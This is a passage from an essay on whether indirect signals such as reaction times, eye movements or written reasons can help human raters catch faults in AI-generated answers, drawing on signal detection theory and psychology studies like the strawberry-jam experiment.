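Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much a weak signal could add. If two graded measures of the same fault have independent noise, the best combination of them has a sensitivity of

combined d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

Suppose a rater's verdicts have a d′ of 1.5, which means she is correct 77.3% of the time if she has no bias. Adding reaction times with a d′ of 0.3 raises the combined d′ to 1.53, or 77.8% correct. Adding a second, equally good rater instead raises it to 2.12, or 86% correct.

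In practice, a second rater would help less than this, because people tend to overlook the same faults. Hiring one also costs more than timing the first rater's responses. But the size of the difference may help explain why agreement among raters was useful in Kaufmann and colleagues' experiment while response times were not. Agreement is based on the stated verdicts of several people, who can notice different things.

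To find out whether an indirect signal improves on verdicts, researchers could give raters texts with known faults and record the signal, the verdict and the rater's stated confidence for each text. They should then check whether adding the signal helps to identify the faults better than the verdict and stated confidence do alone. If the signal only matches stated confidence, researchers could get the same information by asking raters how confident they are.

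### Does asking for reasons help?

Companies can also try to learn more from raters by asking them to explain their choices, but this may change the choices. In a 1991 study, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who first analyzed their reasons had an average correlation of 0.11 with those of expert tasters, compared with 0.55 for other students. Wilson and Schooler argued that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, then adjust their preferences to match. A rater could similarly give too much weight to a typing error because it is easier to describe than a confusing structure.

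Several meta-analyses have found no reliable support for the broader claim that people decide better without conscious thought, so we shouldn't conclude that raters should trust their first impressions. In 2013, Reinhard and colleagues reported that people detected lies better after a period of unconscious thought, but two later experiments with 226 people in all found no significant difference between judgments made immediately, after conscious deliberation and after unconscious thought. These experiments tested the effect of deliberating, not of writing down reasons, so they don't contradict the jam study.

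Whether reasons help probably depends on the kind of fault. A preference for one jam may have no justification beyond its taste. But if a rater says that a program fails when a list is empty, someone can run it and check. Looking for a reason may also lead her to reread a passage she had skimmed. A company could limit the harm by recording her choice before asking for an explanation, then letting her revise the choice. Her response time would then also exclude the time she spends writing.

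### Beyond grammar

Grammar is an unusually good place to look for knowledge that people have but don't report. A native English speaker has met subject–verb agreement in countless sentences since childhood, which is why her brain activity or reading times might reveal an error she doesn't report. There is no reason to assume that she has similar knowledge of tax law or battery chemistry. If she has never learned when a treaty was signed, these measures won't reveal a wrong date.

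For their experiment, Chang and colleagues chose topics that people had probably heard of but didn't know well, and used language models whose answers usually had no errors obvious to such readers. The workers' eye and mouse movements could reflect what interested them, but were unlikely to reveal factual errors that the workers couldn't recognize.

For some raters, judging computer code may be more like judging grammar. An experienced programmer has read thousands of loops, so one that stops too early might look odd to her before she can say why. Researchers would have to test this separately, because a rater who has only recently learned the programming language may not react this way.

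Reading behaviour and response times are less promising for long arguments. An answer might assume on its first page that a company's costs are fixed and on its third that they fall as it grows. Each sentence can be grammatical, plausible and easy to read. A rater can notice the contradiction only if she remembers the first assumption and connects it with the second. If she doesn't, she has no unstated judgment for these measures to detect, as with the question about burying survivors. Asking her to list the argument's assumptions is more likely to help.
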